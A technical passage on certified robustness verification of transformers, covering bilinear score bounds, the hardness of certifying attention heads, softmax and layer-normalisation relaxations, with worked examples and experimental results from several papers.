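The standard linear bounds on a product follow from the signs of four expressions. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ cannot be negative, and neither can the other three products of a distance from an end of one range and a distance from an end of the other. Multiplying them out gives two lower and two upper bounds:

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$

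$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y .$$

These are the McCormick planes, after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976. Each is exact along two edges of the rectangle and loosest at the corner where the other two edges meet.

When both variables range over [−1, 1], the upper planes are $1 + x - y$ and $1 - x + y$. Both equal 1 at the centre, where the product is 0. No upper plane can be lower there, because the product equals 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the plane must be at least 1 at both corners and therefore at their midpoint.

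In general the excess at the centre is the product of the two half-widths. Halving both ranges cuts the excess to a quarter, so splitting works well for a single product. But if a query and a key each have 64 entries, there are 128 ranges in total, and splitting every range once would produce $2^{128}$ pieces.

Bound propagation normally carries one lower and one upper plane per product, so only one plane from each row above can be used. Shi and colleagues used the first in each row and proved that no plane has a smaller average gap over the rectangle. Their formulas need only a few arithmetic operations, whereas an earlier method for recurrent networks searched for each plane by gradient descent. For a quotient $x/y$ with positive $y$, they bounded $1/y$ and then multiplied by $x$, so every division adds another product.

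Huang and colleagues observed that any mixture of the two upper planes has the same average gap from the product, and the same holds for the two lower planes. On [−1, 1] the upper mixtures are $1 + \alpha(y - x)$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ makes the bound exact at the corner (−1, 1), but it exceeds the product by 4 at (1, −1). Setting $\alpha = 1$ does the reverse, and $\alpha = 0$ gives an excess of 2 at both. The best choice depends on which inputs come closest to violating the specification, and nobody knows these in advance. Huang and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to adjust $\alpha$ for each product, with the final certified bound as the objective.

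The tests used small sentiment classifiers with one to three attention layers. On the three-layer model for Yelp reviews, the average distance that one word's embedding could provably move without changing the classification rose from 0.1300 to 0.1415, about 9%. Checking one distance on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes. The gain is modest partly because every mixture in the formula still equals 1 at the centre, so tuning shifts the error around the rectangle without removing it.

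Bounding each product separately causes a second loss of precision. Suppose the query is $(t, t)$ and the key is $(r, -r)$, with $t$ and $r$ in [−1, 1]. The score before scaling is $tr - tr$, which is always zero, but separate bounds on the two products allow anything between −2 and 2. Multiplying the query and key matrices together first would reveal the cancellation, because their product $M$ is zero, but a verifier that works through the layer one operation at a time does not do this.

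### A token attending to itself

In most transformers each position attends to itself, so some scores multiply a query and a key computed from the same token. In the simplest case the token has one entry $x$ in [−1, 1], the query and key both copy it, and the score is $x^2$. Interval arithmetic multiplies [−1, 1] by [−1, 1] and returns [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1] because the two factors always have the same sign.

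The McCormick planes do not fix this, because with $y = x$ the lower planes become $2x - 1$ and $-2x - 1$, which both equal −1 at $x = 0$. A verifier that detects that the expression is a square can use the tangent at zero as its lower bound, which gives the correct minimum of 0.

For a real head, the score $x_i^\top M x_i$ combines squares with products of different entries and can be negative, so a rule for single squares is not enough. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an exact bound on this score when the token ranges over a ball. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that handles all the squares and products of a token's entries jointly. The same technique can be loose for a score between two different tokens in balls away from the origin. On small synthetic examples, its bound was up to 1.4 times the exact maximum.

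### How hard one head is

Improving the planes does not settle whether some other method could always find the exact worst case quickly. Ataei answers this question in a preprint for a single attention head. The head's matrices are fixed, and each token varies independently within its own set. The specification concerns one number that is a linear function of the head's output, such as the head's contribution to the difference between the scores of two candidate words. The task is to find the largest possible value of this number.

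| What varies | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|
| The scores themselves, each in its own interval, with fixed values | Exact, by sorting |
| The key tokens, in boxes or ellipsoids, with a fixed query | Polynomial time, to any chosen accuracy |
| Every token, including the query, over an explicit list | Polynomial time, to any chosen accuracy |
| The query and one key, in balls centred at zero, with fixed values | Polynomial time |
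| The query and one key, in boxes | NP-hard |
| The query and one key, in boxes, with a score that moves over a range of 1.12 to 2 | No polynomial-time bound is always within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP |
| The query and several keys, or varying values, in balls | Open |

A box lets every entry of a vector vary independently within an interval. P = NP would mean that NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, which few researchers expect.

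The NP-hardness proof starts from the maximum cut problem: divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The key token holds one number $y_a$ per vertex, and the query token holds two numbers per edge, all between −1 and 1. A matrix due to Alon and Naor makes the score, before scaling, equal to

$$\sum_{\text{edges } ab} \big( p_{ab}\,(y_a - y_b) + r_{ab}\,(y_b - y_a) \big),$$

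where $p_{ab}$ and $r_{ab}$ are the query's two numbers for the edge. The sum is linear in each variable separately, so it reaches its maximum with every variable at −1 or 1. The vertex numbers then define two groups. An edge inside a group contributes nothing, and an edge between the groups contributes 4 if the query chooses the right signs. The largest score is thus four times the maximum cut.

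To complete the head, Ataei divides this score by the sum $T$ of the absolute values of the matrix entries, sets the query's score with itself to 0, and gives the key the value 1 and the query the value 0. The output is then $e^s/(e^s + 1)$, where $s$ is the scaled score, and it rises with $s$. For a triangle, $T$ is 12 and the maximum cut is 2, because no division of the vertices into two groups cuts all three edges. The largest scaled score is 8/12, which gives an output of about 0.66. If all three edges could be cut, the largest scaled score would be 1 and the output about 0.73. A verifier that could decide whether the output ever reaches 0.7 would therefore decide whether all three edges can be cut, and the same translation works for every graph.

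This proof uses the softmax only as an increasing function of one score. Ataei concludes that certification is hard because of the product of a varying query with the keys, not because of the softmax. The same construction works for sparsemax, a piecewise linear replacement for the softmax, because sparsemax also increases with the score over the range used here. The number of tokens is not the cause either, since there are only two and it is the number of entries in each token that grows with the graph.

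The result on approximation uses almost the same head. Ataei scales the score by an estimate of its own maximum, which semidefinite programming can compute to within a factor of 1.785, so that the score always moves by a moderate amount. If a polynomial-time algorithm returned an upper bound that exceeded the worst case by at most 1/200 of the output's range, inverting $e^s/(e^s + 1)$ would turn that bound into an estimate of the maximum cut within a factor of 1.038. Håstad proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor below 17/16, about 1.063, unless P = NP.

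In practice, the theorem is weaker than the word "inapproximable" suggests. An error of half a percent of the output's range would rarely spoil a certificate, and the theorem does not exclude a fast method that is always accurate to within, say, 5%. Ataei did not try to find the largest constant for which the proof works. He also notes a stricter limit for the scores themselves. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely used but unproved assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can estimate the largest value of a purely bilinear score over two boxes within a factor below Grothendieck's constant, which lies between 1.676 and 1.783. Both results concern heads built to encode graphs, and trained heads may be easier.

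### Fixed queries and listed words

If the query token cannot move, each score depends on one key token only, and the problem separates. Let $h_j$ be the value of token $j$, read in the direction that the specification concerns. The head's output in that direction is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The denominator is positive, so the output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$ is positive. Each term of this sum involves a different token, so the verifier can maximise the terms one at a time:

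$$H(\lambda) = \sum_j \max_{x_j} \, e^{s_j(x_j)} \big( h_j(x_j) - \lambda \big).$$

$H$ falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, and the value of $\lambda$ at which $H$ crosses zero is the exact worst case. The verifier can find this value by bisection. The tokens that achieve the maxima at this $\lambda$ form the strongest attack, an input that attains the worst case.

An example with two keys shows how loose separate bounds on attention weights and values can be. The fixed query position has score 0 and value 0. The other key has score $t$ and value $1 - t$, where $t$ is in [−1, 1], so its attention weight rises as its value falls. Intervals bound its weight by 0.73 and its value by 2, so they bound the output by 1.46. The exact maximum output is the $\lambda$ at which $H(\lambda) = \max_t[e^t(1 - t - \lambda)] - \lambda$ is zero. The maximum over $t$ is $e^{-\lambda}$, at $t = -\lambda$, so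 $H(\lambda) = e^{-\lambda} - \lambda$, which is zero at $\lambda \approx 0.567$. The interval bound is more than two and a half times too high because it combines the weight at $t = 1$ with the value at $t = -1$.

For boxes and ellipsoids, each maximisation reduces to a search along the edge of a two-dimensional region, because a token affects the result only through its score and its value. In Ataei's tests with eight-dimensional tokens, the whole calculation took 0.11 seconds for ten keys and 115 seconds for ten thousand.

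The problem is also tractable when each word comes from a list, even if the query word can change. The verifier fixes each candidate for the query in turn, solves the resulting problem and keeps the largest answer. For the twenty-word sentence with five options per position, it solves five problems with 95 candidate keys each, even though the sentence has about 95 trillion variants.

These tractable cases apply mainly to the first layer. Huang and colleagues note that in their models, perturbing a single token perturbs every position from the second attention layer on, so a query there is no longer fixed. The list method also fails after the first layer, because the vector at each position then depends on the words at other positions. It may take trillions of values instead of five, and it no longer varies independently of its neighbours. Ataei treats one head at a time and does not claim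 an exact method for a stack of layers.

### No global Lipschitz constant

Another way to certify a network avoids bounding individual operations. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le K \, \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x',$$

and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. If a classifier's margin is 0.4 at some input and changes at most 8 times as fast as the input, no input within a distance of 0.05 can change the label. For a network of linear maps and ReLUs, multiplying together the largest stretching factors of the matrices gives a valid $K$. The result may be far too large, but it comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

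Attention has no such constant on unbounded inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), later an ICML paper. Their argument is easiest to follow with one-entry tokens and scores $s_{ij} = a\,x_i x_j$, where $a$ is a nonzero constant. Place token $i$ at zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to all $n$ tokens and outputs their mean. The derivative of this output with respect to $x_i$ is

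$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = a \, \mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n) + \frac{1}{n},$$

and the variance can be as large as one likes.

With $a = 1$ and three tokens at 0, $c$ and $-c$, the derivative is 1 for $c = 1$, 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$. The product is again the cause, because it multiplies every change in the query by the other token. When $c = 10$, moving $x_i$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the other two scores from 0 to 1 and −1. Attention shifts towards the token at 10, and the output jumps from 0 to about 5.8. Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help. A score based on the distance between query and key has a global Lipschitz constant if both use the same matrix.

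On a closed and bounded input set, the derivative of dot-product attention has a maximum, so a Lipschitz constant exists. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) estimates this constant from the diameter of the set and proposes limiting that diameter to control how sharply attention can react to changes in its input. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds for dot-product attention grow with the sequence length and the size of the inputs.

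Without a global constant, a verifier cannot compute one number per attention layer from the weights and reuse it for every input. Certificates may still be possible, because verification usually starts from a bounded input set, such as a ball around an embedding. Kim and colleagues warn that knowing a constant exists on a bounded set does not reveal its size, and that each layer receives inputs from a different set, which depends on the weights of the layers before it.

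Layer normalisation removes part of the second difficulty in models that apply it before attention. Leaving aside its learned constants, it never returns a vector longer than $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the earlier layers produce. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with $d = 768$ entries per token, that limit is about 27.7. The derivative depends on the squared length, which can reach 768 before accounting for the learned matrices and the scaling of the scores, so a constant derived from this limit alone is probably too large for a useful certificate.

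## Bounding the softmax

Once a verifier has bounded the scores, often with only an interval $[s_j^-, s_j^+]$ for each, it must bound the attention weights that the softmax computes from them. The softmax consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, and how tight the bounds are depends largely on whether the verifier treats these steps separately or together.

### The range of a single weight

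If two scores both lie in [0, 1], step-by-step interval arithmetic puts each exponential in [1, 2.72] and their sum in [2, 5.44]. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, gives each attention weight the range [0.18, 1.36]. No weight can exceed 1, but the upper bound does because the calculation uses a score of 1 in the numerator and a score of 0 for the same token in the denominator.

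The error is much larger when one token dominates. If the first score lies in [5, 7] and the second in [0, 1], the first weight lies between 0.982 and 0.999, but interval arithmetic returns [0.14, 7.34]. Shi and colleagues used interval arithmetic for all operations as a baseline. On a one-layer classifier for Yelp reviews, it could certify that the prediction stays the same only when one word's embedding moves by at most about 0.0003 on average, compared with 0.48 for their linear bounds.

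Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_j}$ removes the repeated score:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m \neq j} e^{s_m - s_j}} .$$

In this form the weight clearly rises with its own score and falls with every other score. It is therefore smallest when its own score is at the lower end and all the others are at their upper ends, and largest in the opposite case:

$$a_j^- = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m \neq j} e^{s_m^+ - s_j^-}}, \qquad a_j^+ = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m \neq j} e^{s_m^- - s_j^+}} .$$

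For two scores in [0, 1], each softmax weight lies in $[1/(1+e),\, 1/(1+e^{-1})]$, or about [0.27, 0.73]. This range is exact if the scores can vary independently. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in terms of bounds on the differences $s_m - s_j$, which a verifier may be able to bound more tightly than the scores. Ataei proves that if no score interval is wider than $\Delta$, each weight stays within a factor $e^\Delta$ of its value at the midpoints of the intervals, regardless of the number of tokens.

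### From linear to convex bounds

A fixed range does not show how a weight depends on the scores, and bound propagation needs this dependence to trace its bounds back to the input. Shi and colleagues obtained linear bounds by bounding each step of the softmax in turn. The chord between the end points bounds the exponential from above, and a tangent bounds it from below. Adding these lines gives bounds on the denominator. A chord and a tangent then bound its reciprocal, and the planes for products bound the reciprocal times the numerator. Each step adds error, which widens the range that the next step starts from. In 2021 Bonaert and colleagues removed the final multiplication by writing the softmax in terms of score differences.

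Wei and colleagues keep the bounds curved for as long as possible. Their best bounds start from the logarithm of the weight,

$$\log a_j = s_j - \log \sum_m e^{s_m} .$$

The last term, the log-sum-exp function, is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Subtracting it makes $\log a_j$ concave, the opposite property. The method must then apply the exponential to recover the weight. For an upper bound, it replaces this outer exponential with its chord over the known range of $\log a_j$, which gives a concave function that never falls below the weight. For a lower bound with more than two scores, it replaces the exponentials inside the sum with chords, which gives a convex function.

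Convex optimisation software can use these curved bounds directly. Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues replace each curved bound with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the score intervals. The tangent plane lies above the concave upper bound and below the convex lower bound, so both linear bounds are sound. This method linearises once, after combining the steps, whereas the older one linearised at every step.

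The following table shows the bounds the formulas give on the first weight for two scores in [0, 1], evaluated where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each step | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| Closed form for the whole range | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Straight lines for each step | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Convex bounds on the exponentials and the reciprocal | 0.39 | 0.61 |
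| Convex bounds through log-sum-exp | 0.44 | 0.56 |

At this point the linear upper bound is no better than the constant one. Elsewhere it can be worse. When the first score is 1 and the second is 0, it rises to 1.00, although the weight never exceeds 0.73. In synthetic tests, Wei and colleagues found that the linear upper bound's average gap was at least ten times the constant bound's when the weights tended to be small. They prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the other convex one for any number of scores, but prove the corresponding result for the lower bounds only for two scores.

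The improvement helped image classifiers much more than a text classifier. Wei and colleagues trained three networks with self-attention on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and tested 500 images. When every pixel could change by 5/256 of the brightness range, their best bounds raised the certified share from 13.0% to 41.2% on the largest network and from 30.0% to 71.6% on the medium one. On a transformer that classified film reviews with 74% accuracy, the new bounds made no difference for the two smallest perturbations and raised the certified share only from 26.4% to 28.2% for the largest. The experiment does not show which other step limited the certificates for the text classifier.

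No version of the convex bounds was best in every case. One lower bound is tighter when attention is spread over several tokens, and another is tighter when a single token receives most of it. Together, the four methods, including the older linear one, certified 2,628 of the 4,500 image problems, while the best single method certified 2,572.

### Solving for the weighted sum

A verifier usually needs a bound on a sum $\sum_j c_j a_j$ rather than on the individual attention weights $a_j$. The coefficient $c_j$ measures how much attention to token $j$ contributes to the final margin. The weights that minimise this sum depend on the coefficients, which the bounds above do not account for.

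Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, a preprint from May 2026, solve this problem exactly for fixed coefficients and independent score intervals. Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$ and hold every score except $s_i$ fixed. The sum becomes

$$\frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D},$$

where $A$ and $D$ collect the terms of the other tokens. The derivative with respect to $y_i$ has the sign of $c_i D - A$, which does not depend on $y_i$. The sum therefore always rises, always falls or stays constant as $s_i$ increases, so moving $s_i$ to one end of its interval can only help. Repeating this for every token shows that some combination of interval ends attains the minimum.

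With $K$ tokens there are $2^K$ such combinations, but nearly all of them are irrelevant. The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient. At the minimum, with value $\rho$, every token with a coefficient below $\rho$ must have its score at the upper end, and every token with a coefficient above $\rho$ must have it at the lower end. The value of $\rho$ is unknown at the start, but once the coefficients are in order there are only $K + 1$ places where the change from upper to lower ends can occur. The algorithm tries them all:

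1. Sort the tokens by coefficient, smallest first.
2. For each $m$ from 0 to $K$, put the first $m$ scores at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, and calculate the weighted sum.
3. Return the smallest result.

Running totals reduce each calculation to one division, so the total time grows like $K \log K$, the time needed for sorting. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that the property of the interval ends is a classical result about ratios of linear functions. They contribute the reduction to $K + 1$ candidates and its use in a verifier.

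Suppose there are three tokens with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and each score lies in [0, 1]. Each exponential is then either 1 or $e$, and there are four candidates:

| Scores at the upper end | Exponentials | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| First | $e$, 1, 1 | $(1-e)/(e+2) \approx -0.364$ |
| First and second | $e$, $e$, 1 | $(1-e)/(2e+1) \approx -0.267$ |
| All | $e$, $e$, $e$ | 0 |

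The exact minimum is about −0.364. Using the closed form to bound each weight separately gives a range of 0.155 to 0.576, and therefore the weaker bound $-0.576 + 0.155 = -0.421$. This value is unattainable because the first weight reaches 0.576 only if the second token has score 0, whereas the third weight falls to 0.155 only if the second token has score 1. Requiring the weights to add up to one would not rule out this combination, because the second weight could be 0.269, which is within its own range.

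To prove a lower bound above −0.364, a sound method needs more information about the model than the coefficients and the score intervals. Some scores within those intervals produce this value, so a higher bound would be false for some heads.

### Certified images

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the algorithm into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which gets the score intervals from ordinary bound propagation. For the coefficients, it uses guaranteed lower bounds on what each token's value contributes to the margin. This keeps the result sound because attention weights are never negative.

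The main test used small classifiers that cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In each model, one attention layer feeds a linear classifier. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and each may change by up to the stated radius. The percentages refer to images the model classified correctly.

| Task | Tokens | Radius | Certified by CROWN | Certified by Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
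| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The 16-token results average three training runs, with up to 1,000 images per run for two digits and 500 for ten. The 49-token result averages two runs with up to 500 images each. Telling 0 from 1 is about the easiest MNIST task, and the models are about 99% accurate on it. The ten-digit model is 87.5% accurate, and each certificate must rule out nine other labels instead of one. Vertex-CROWN also certifies many more images than CROWN on the ten-digit task, but it fails to certify 87% of the correctly classified images at radius 0.02 and almost 99% at 0.03.

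The gains were also smaller when a residual connection and a nonlinear feed-forward block followed the attention. For these models, Rezazadeh and Davoodi calculated both the CROWN bound and their own for every rival class and kept the better one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the certified share of all test images rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at radius 0.02, for a model with 70.8% accuracy. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 0.4% to 2.6% at radius 0.01, for a model with only 34.6% accuracy.

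On a comparable MNIST block, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, while CROWN alone took 0.11 seconds. The sorting step took an estimated 0.0002 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went into bounding the scores, the values and the later layers in the form the algorithm needs.

Vertex-CROWN had mixed results against α-CROWN, a variant that tunes the slopes of its linear bounds for each problem. On small synthetic attention blocks with four tokens, Vertex-CROWN certified 15 of 24 cases at radius 0.05, compared with 12 for α-CROWN, and was more than 40 times faster. On a model with several heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more cases at radius 0.03 (41.0% against 33.7%) but fewer at 0.05 (6.7% against 16.3%).

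A separate synthetic test used longer sequences, with 600 trials for each length. At 128 tokens, the average lower bound on the margin was −0.532 with the exact algorithm and −0.667 with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues. However, neither method certified any trial with 32 or more tokens. All these models have one block and no layer normalisation, and the reported rates come from ordinary floating-point arithmetic without outward rounding.

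### What score intervals leave out

The scores for one query position depend on each other because they all use the same query. Suppose a head reads two tokens whose keys both equal 1, and the query $q$ lies in [0, 1]. Both scores equal $q$, so both weights are one half, and with coefficients −1 and 1 the weighted sum is zero. Vertex-Softmax receives only the interval [0, 1] for each score and returns a lower bound of −0.46, which would require scores of 1 and 0. Bounding the difference between the scores directly would give the exact answer here, because that difference is always zero. With many tokens, the set of possible scores can have a complicated shape that no list of intervals describes.

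Bounding scores and values separately causes a more serious loss of precision, because the same token determines both. In the earlier example with two keys, where one key's value falls as its score rises, the exact maximum output was 0.567, but separate intervals gave a bound of 1.46. Vertex-Softmax also gives 1.46, because it replaces the value by its maximum before maximising the attention weight.

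Ataei shows that such an error is unavoidable without information that links scores to values. A second head with the same ranges, but whose score and value can vary independently, can output 1.46. A method that receives only the ranges cannot distinguish the two heads, so a bound below 1.46 would be wrong for the second one.

He measured this effect on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts, holding the query fixed so that he could compute the exact worst case. When each of the other tokens could move by 0.2% of its length, a certificate that bounds the weights and the values separately overshot the worst case by a median of 17% of the output's total range of movement. A semidefinite certificate that bounds them jointly overshot by 0.4%. CROWN overshot by 2%, probably because its linear bounds retain part of the connection between a token's score and its value. At a radius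 of 2% of the token's length, CROWN lost this advantage, overshooting by 26% compared with 22% for the separate certificate. The pattern fits the image experiments, where Vertex-CROWN gained most over CROWN at larger radii, and is a good reason to compute both bounds and keep the better one.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also measured the losses on tiny artificial examples. With one attention row, replacing the log-sum-exp bounds with the exact algorithm improved the lower bound by 0.048. Of the remaining gap of 0.205, 0.157 came from bounding the values separately and 0.048 from ignoring correlations between scores. In larger models, the verifier also loses precision by minimising each query position separately, because it may add up worst cases that no single input produces together. This accounted for 0.151 of a remaining gap of 0.379 in a two-row example. Bounds on the layers after attention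 can also be loose there, and they contributed 0.625 in an example with a ReLU network after the attention layer.

### Softmax or scores?

Rezazadeh and Davoodi write that transformers remain harder to verify than feed-forward networks because of softmax attention. Ataei argues that the difficulty lies in the bilinear score, not the softmax. The two claims concern different questions, though they appear to contradict each other.

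Ataei proves that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard when the query and key both vary. Fixing the query makes the problem tractable for a single head, which suggests that the hardness comes from the query and key varying together. Vertex-Softmax supports this explanation. When the scores have independent intervals and the values are fixed, sorting a list solves the softmax problem exactly, even for thousands of tokens.

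Rezazadeh and Davoodi ask where existing verifiers lose certificates. A hardness theorem cannot answer this, because software may handle even an easy step badly. On binary MNIST, Vertex-CROWN reached 77.8% and CROWN 20.3%, which is good evidence that CROWN's treatment of attention after the scores was looser than necessary in that setting. Some of the gain may come from the products of attention weights and values rather than from the softmax, because CROWN relaxes the two separately and Vertex-CROWN replaces both relaxations with a single calculation.

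The best evidence for a trained language model is Ataei's experiment on GPT-2 small, where CROWN already used the convex softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. At a radius of 0.2% of each token's length, letting the query token move as well raised CROWN's median overshoot from 2% to 19% of the output's range. The softmax contributes to this increase because a moving query also widens the range of the log attention weights by a factor of about 2.4.

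Ataei also tested whole blocks of GPT-2 small and estimated how much each operation adds to the looseness of bounds that treat operations one at a time. The nonlinear units of the feed-forward block and the products of attention weights and values together accounted for 79% to 92% of the looseness. Even a perfect softmax bound would therefore leave most of the looseness for this model and these small perturbations.

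## Why layer normalisation loosens bounds

Attention contains three of the four steps in a transformer layer that are not piecewise linear. Layer normalisation, the fourth, occurs twice in every layer and usually once more before the output. It processes each token's vector separately, so it adds no dependencies between positions. It is difficult to bound because it divides every entry of the vector by a number computed from all of them.

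### The cost of each step

For a vector with $d$ entries, a verifier that works through the formula one operation at a time meets the following steps.

| Step | Computation | Cost to a verifier that uses linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_c z_c$ | None, because it is linear |
| Centring | $z_c - \mu$ | None, because it is linear |
| Variance | $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_c (z_c - \mu)^2$ | One relaxation per square, $d$ in total |
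| Square root | $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}$ | One relaxation |
| Division | $(z_c - \mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}$ | One relaxation for the reciprocal and $d$ for the products |
| Scale and shift | Multiply by $\gamma_c$, add $\beta_c$ | No new error, but the existing error grows or shrinks by the factor $\lvert\gamma_c\rvert$ |

For GPT-2 small, with 768 entries per token, this makes 1,538 relaxations each time the model normalises one token.

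Centring loosens bounds unless they are linear. For example, if every entry equals the same unknown $s$ in [0, 1], the centred entries are all zero. Linear bounds give exactly zero because the terms in $s$ cancel, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1].

Shi and colleagues bound these steps as they do in the softmax, using chords and tangents, and planes for products. The chord and tangent switch places only for the square root, which is concave, so the chord gives the lower bound and the tangent the upper bound.

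A square root needs a nonnegative input, so Shi and colleagues require the lower line for each square to stay at or above zero over its whole range. If a centred entry can be either positive or negative, the only tangent that meets this condition is the horizontal line at zero. The lower bound on the variance then includes no contribution from that entry.

Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) skips the mean and divides each entry by $\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m z_m^2 + \eta}$. It is hardly easier to bound than layer normalisation, because it keeps the squares, the square root and the division, and the steps it drops, computing and subtracting the mean, barely loosen the bounds.

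Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, has a similar formula but adds no relaxation error. During training, it computes the mean and variance of each entry over a batch of examples. After training, it uses fixed stored values instead, so it multiplies each entry by one constant and adds another. An engineer can merge this map with a neighbouring weight matrix.

### Numerator and denominator move together

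Take the two-entry vector $(t, -t)$ with $t$ in [1, 2], and leave aside the learned constants. The mean is zero and the variance is $t^2$, so the first output is

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + \eta}} .$$

With $\eta = 0.00001$, a typical value, this lies between 0.999995 and 1, so the output is almost exactly (1, −1) whatever the value of $t$.

A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets [1, 2] for each, up to a tiny correction, and so bounds the quotient by [0.5, 2]. The upper end would require $t = 2$ in the numerator and $t = 1$ in the denominator. Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between the two. Applying the chords, tangents and product planes of Shi and colleagues to this example gives a range of about 0.80 to 1.73, still far too wide for a quotient that is nearly constant. Splitting the range of $t$ also helps. Plain intervals computed separately for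 $t$ in [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] give [0.67, 1.5] overall, but a real vector has hundreds of entries to split.

The preprint *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a limit that holds for every input. Let $y$ be the normalised vector. Its entries sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most $d$. If one entry is $y_k$, the other $d - 1$ entries sum to $-y_k$, so their squares sum to at least $y_k^2/(d-1)$. Therefore

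$$y_k^2 + \frac{y_k^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad |y_k| \le \sqrt{d-1} .$$

The limit remains sound when the constant $\eta$ is included, because $\eta$ can only shrink the vector. For two entries the limit is 1, which tightens the interval result from [0.5, 2] to [0.5, 1]. For 768 entries it is about 27.7, whereas a normalised entry typically has magnitude about 1. The limit therefore rules out absurd bounds but does not replace a tight relaxation.

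The closed form for the softmax avoids the same problem because each attention weight rises with its own score and falls with all the others. Differentiating the normalised entry $y_c$ shows how far this carries over:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_c} = \frac{d - 1 - y_c^2}{d\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_m} = -\,\frac{1 + y_c\,y_m}{d\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}} \quad (m \neq c).$$

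A normalised entry $y_c$ never falls when its own input rises, because $y_c^2$ is at most $d - 1$. The effect of another input $m$ depends on the sign of $1 + y_c y_m$, which can change within the input set. For the input vector (1, 2, 3), the third output is 1.225. Raising the middle entry to 2.1 lowers that output to 1.182, but raising the first entry to 1.1 increases it to 1.246, because the vector becomes less spread out. No fixed choice of interval ends gives the extreme values, so the closed form for the softmax has no direct counterpart here.

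### When the variance is close to zero

For the same vector $(t, -t)$, layer normalisation behaves very differently near $t = 0$, where the derivative of the first output is $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, or about 316 for $\eta = 0.00001$. Increasing $t$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the first output from 0 to about 0.95. This steepness is a property of the function, so even a perfect verifier would report it.

Some transformers rely on layer normalisation to amplify weak signals. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson et al., 2025), which collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, lists this among the layer's uses. One method stores a truth value as a pair, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Either pair has mean zero and variance one, so normalisation leaves it practically unchanged. If the pair has shrunk to (0.01, −0.01), normalisation brings it back to about (0.95, −0.95). In such a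 model, if the input set lets a weak signal cross zero, the stored value really can reverse.

Relaxation adds a much larger error of its own. When $t$ ranges over [−1, 1], the true output stays between −1 and 1. Bounding each step separately puts the numerator in [−1, 1] and the variance in [0, 1], so the denominator can be as small as $\sqrt{\eta} \approx 0.003$. The quotient then ranges from −316 to 316, although no input combines a large numerator with such a small denominator. Applying the limit of $\sqrt{d-1}$ restores the exact range here.

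Layer normalisation has a global Lipschitz constant, unlike dot-product attention. Apart from the learned scale, its derivative stretches a change in the input by at most $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}$. But without a lower bound on the variance, the constant is 316, and two normalisations in a row would give 100,000. Useful certificates therefore depend on proving that the variance stays well above zero.

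### The variance over a ball

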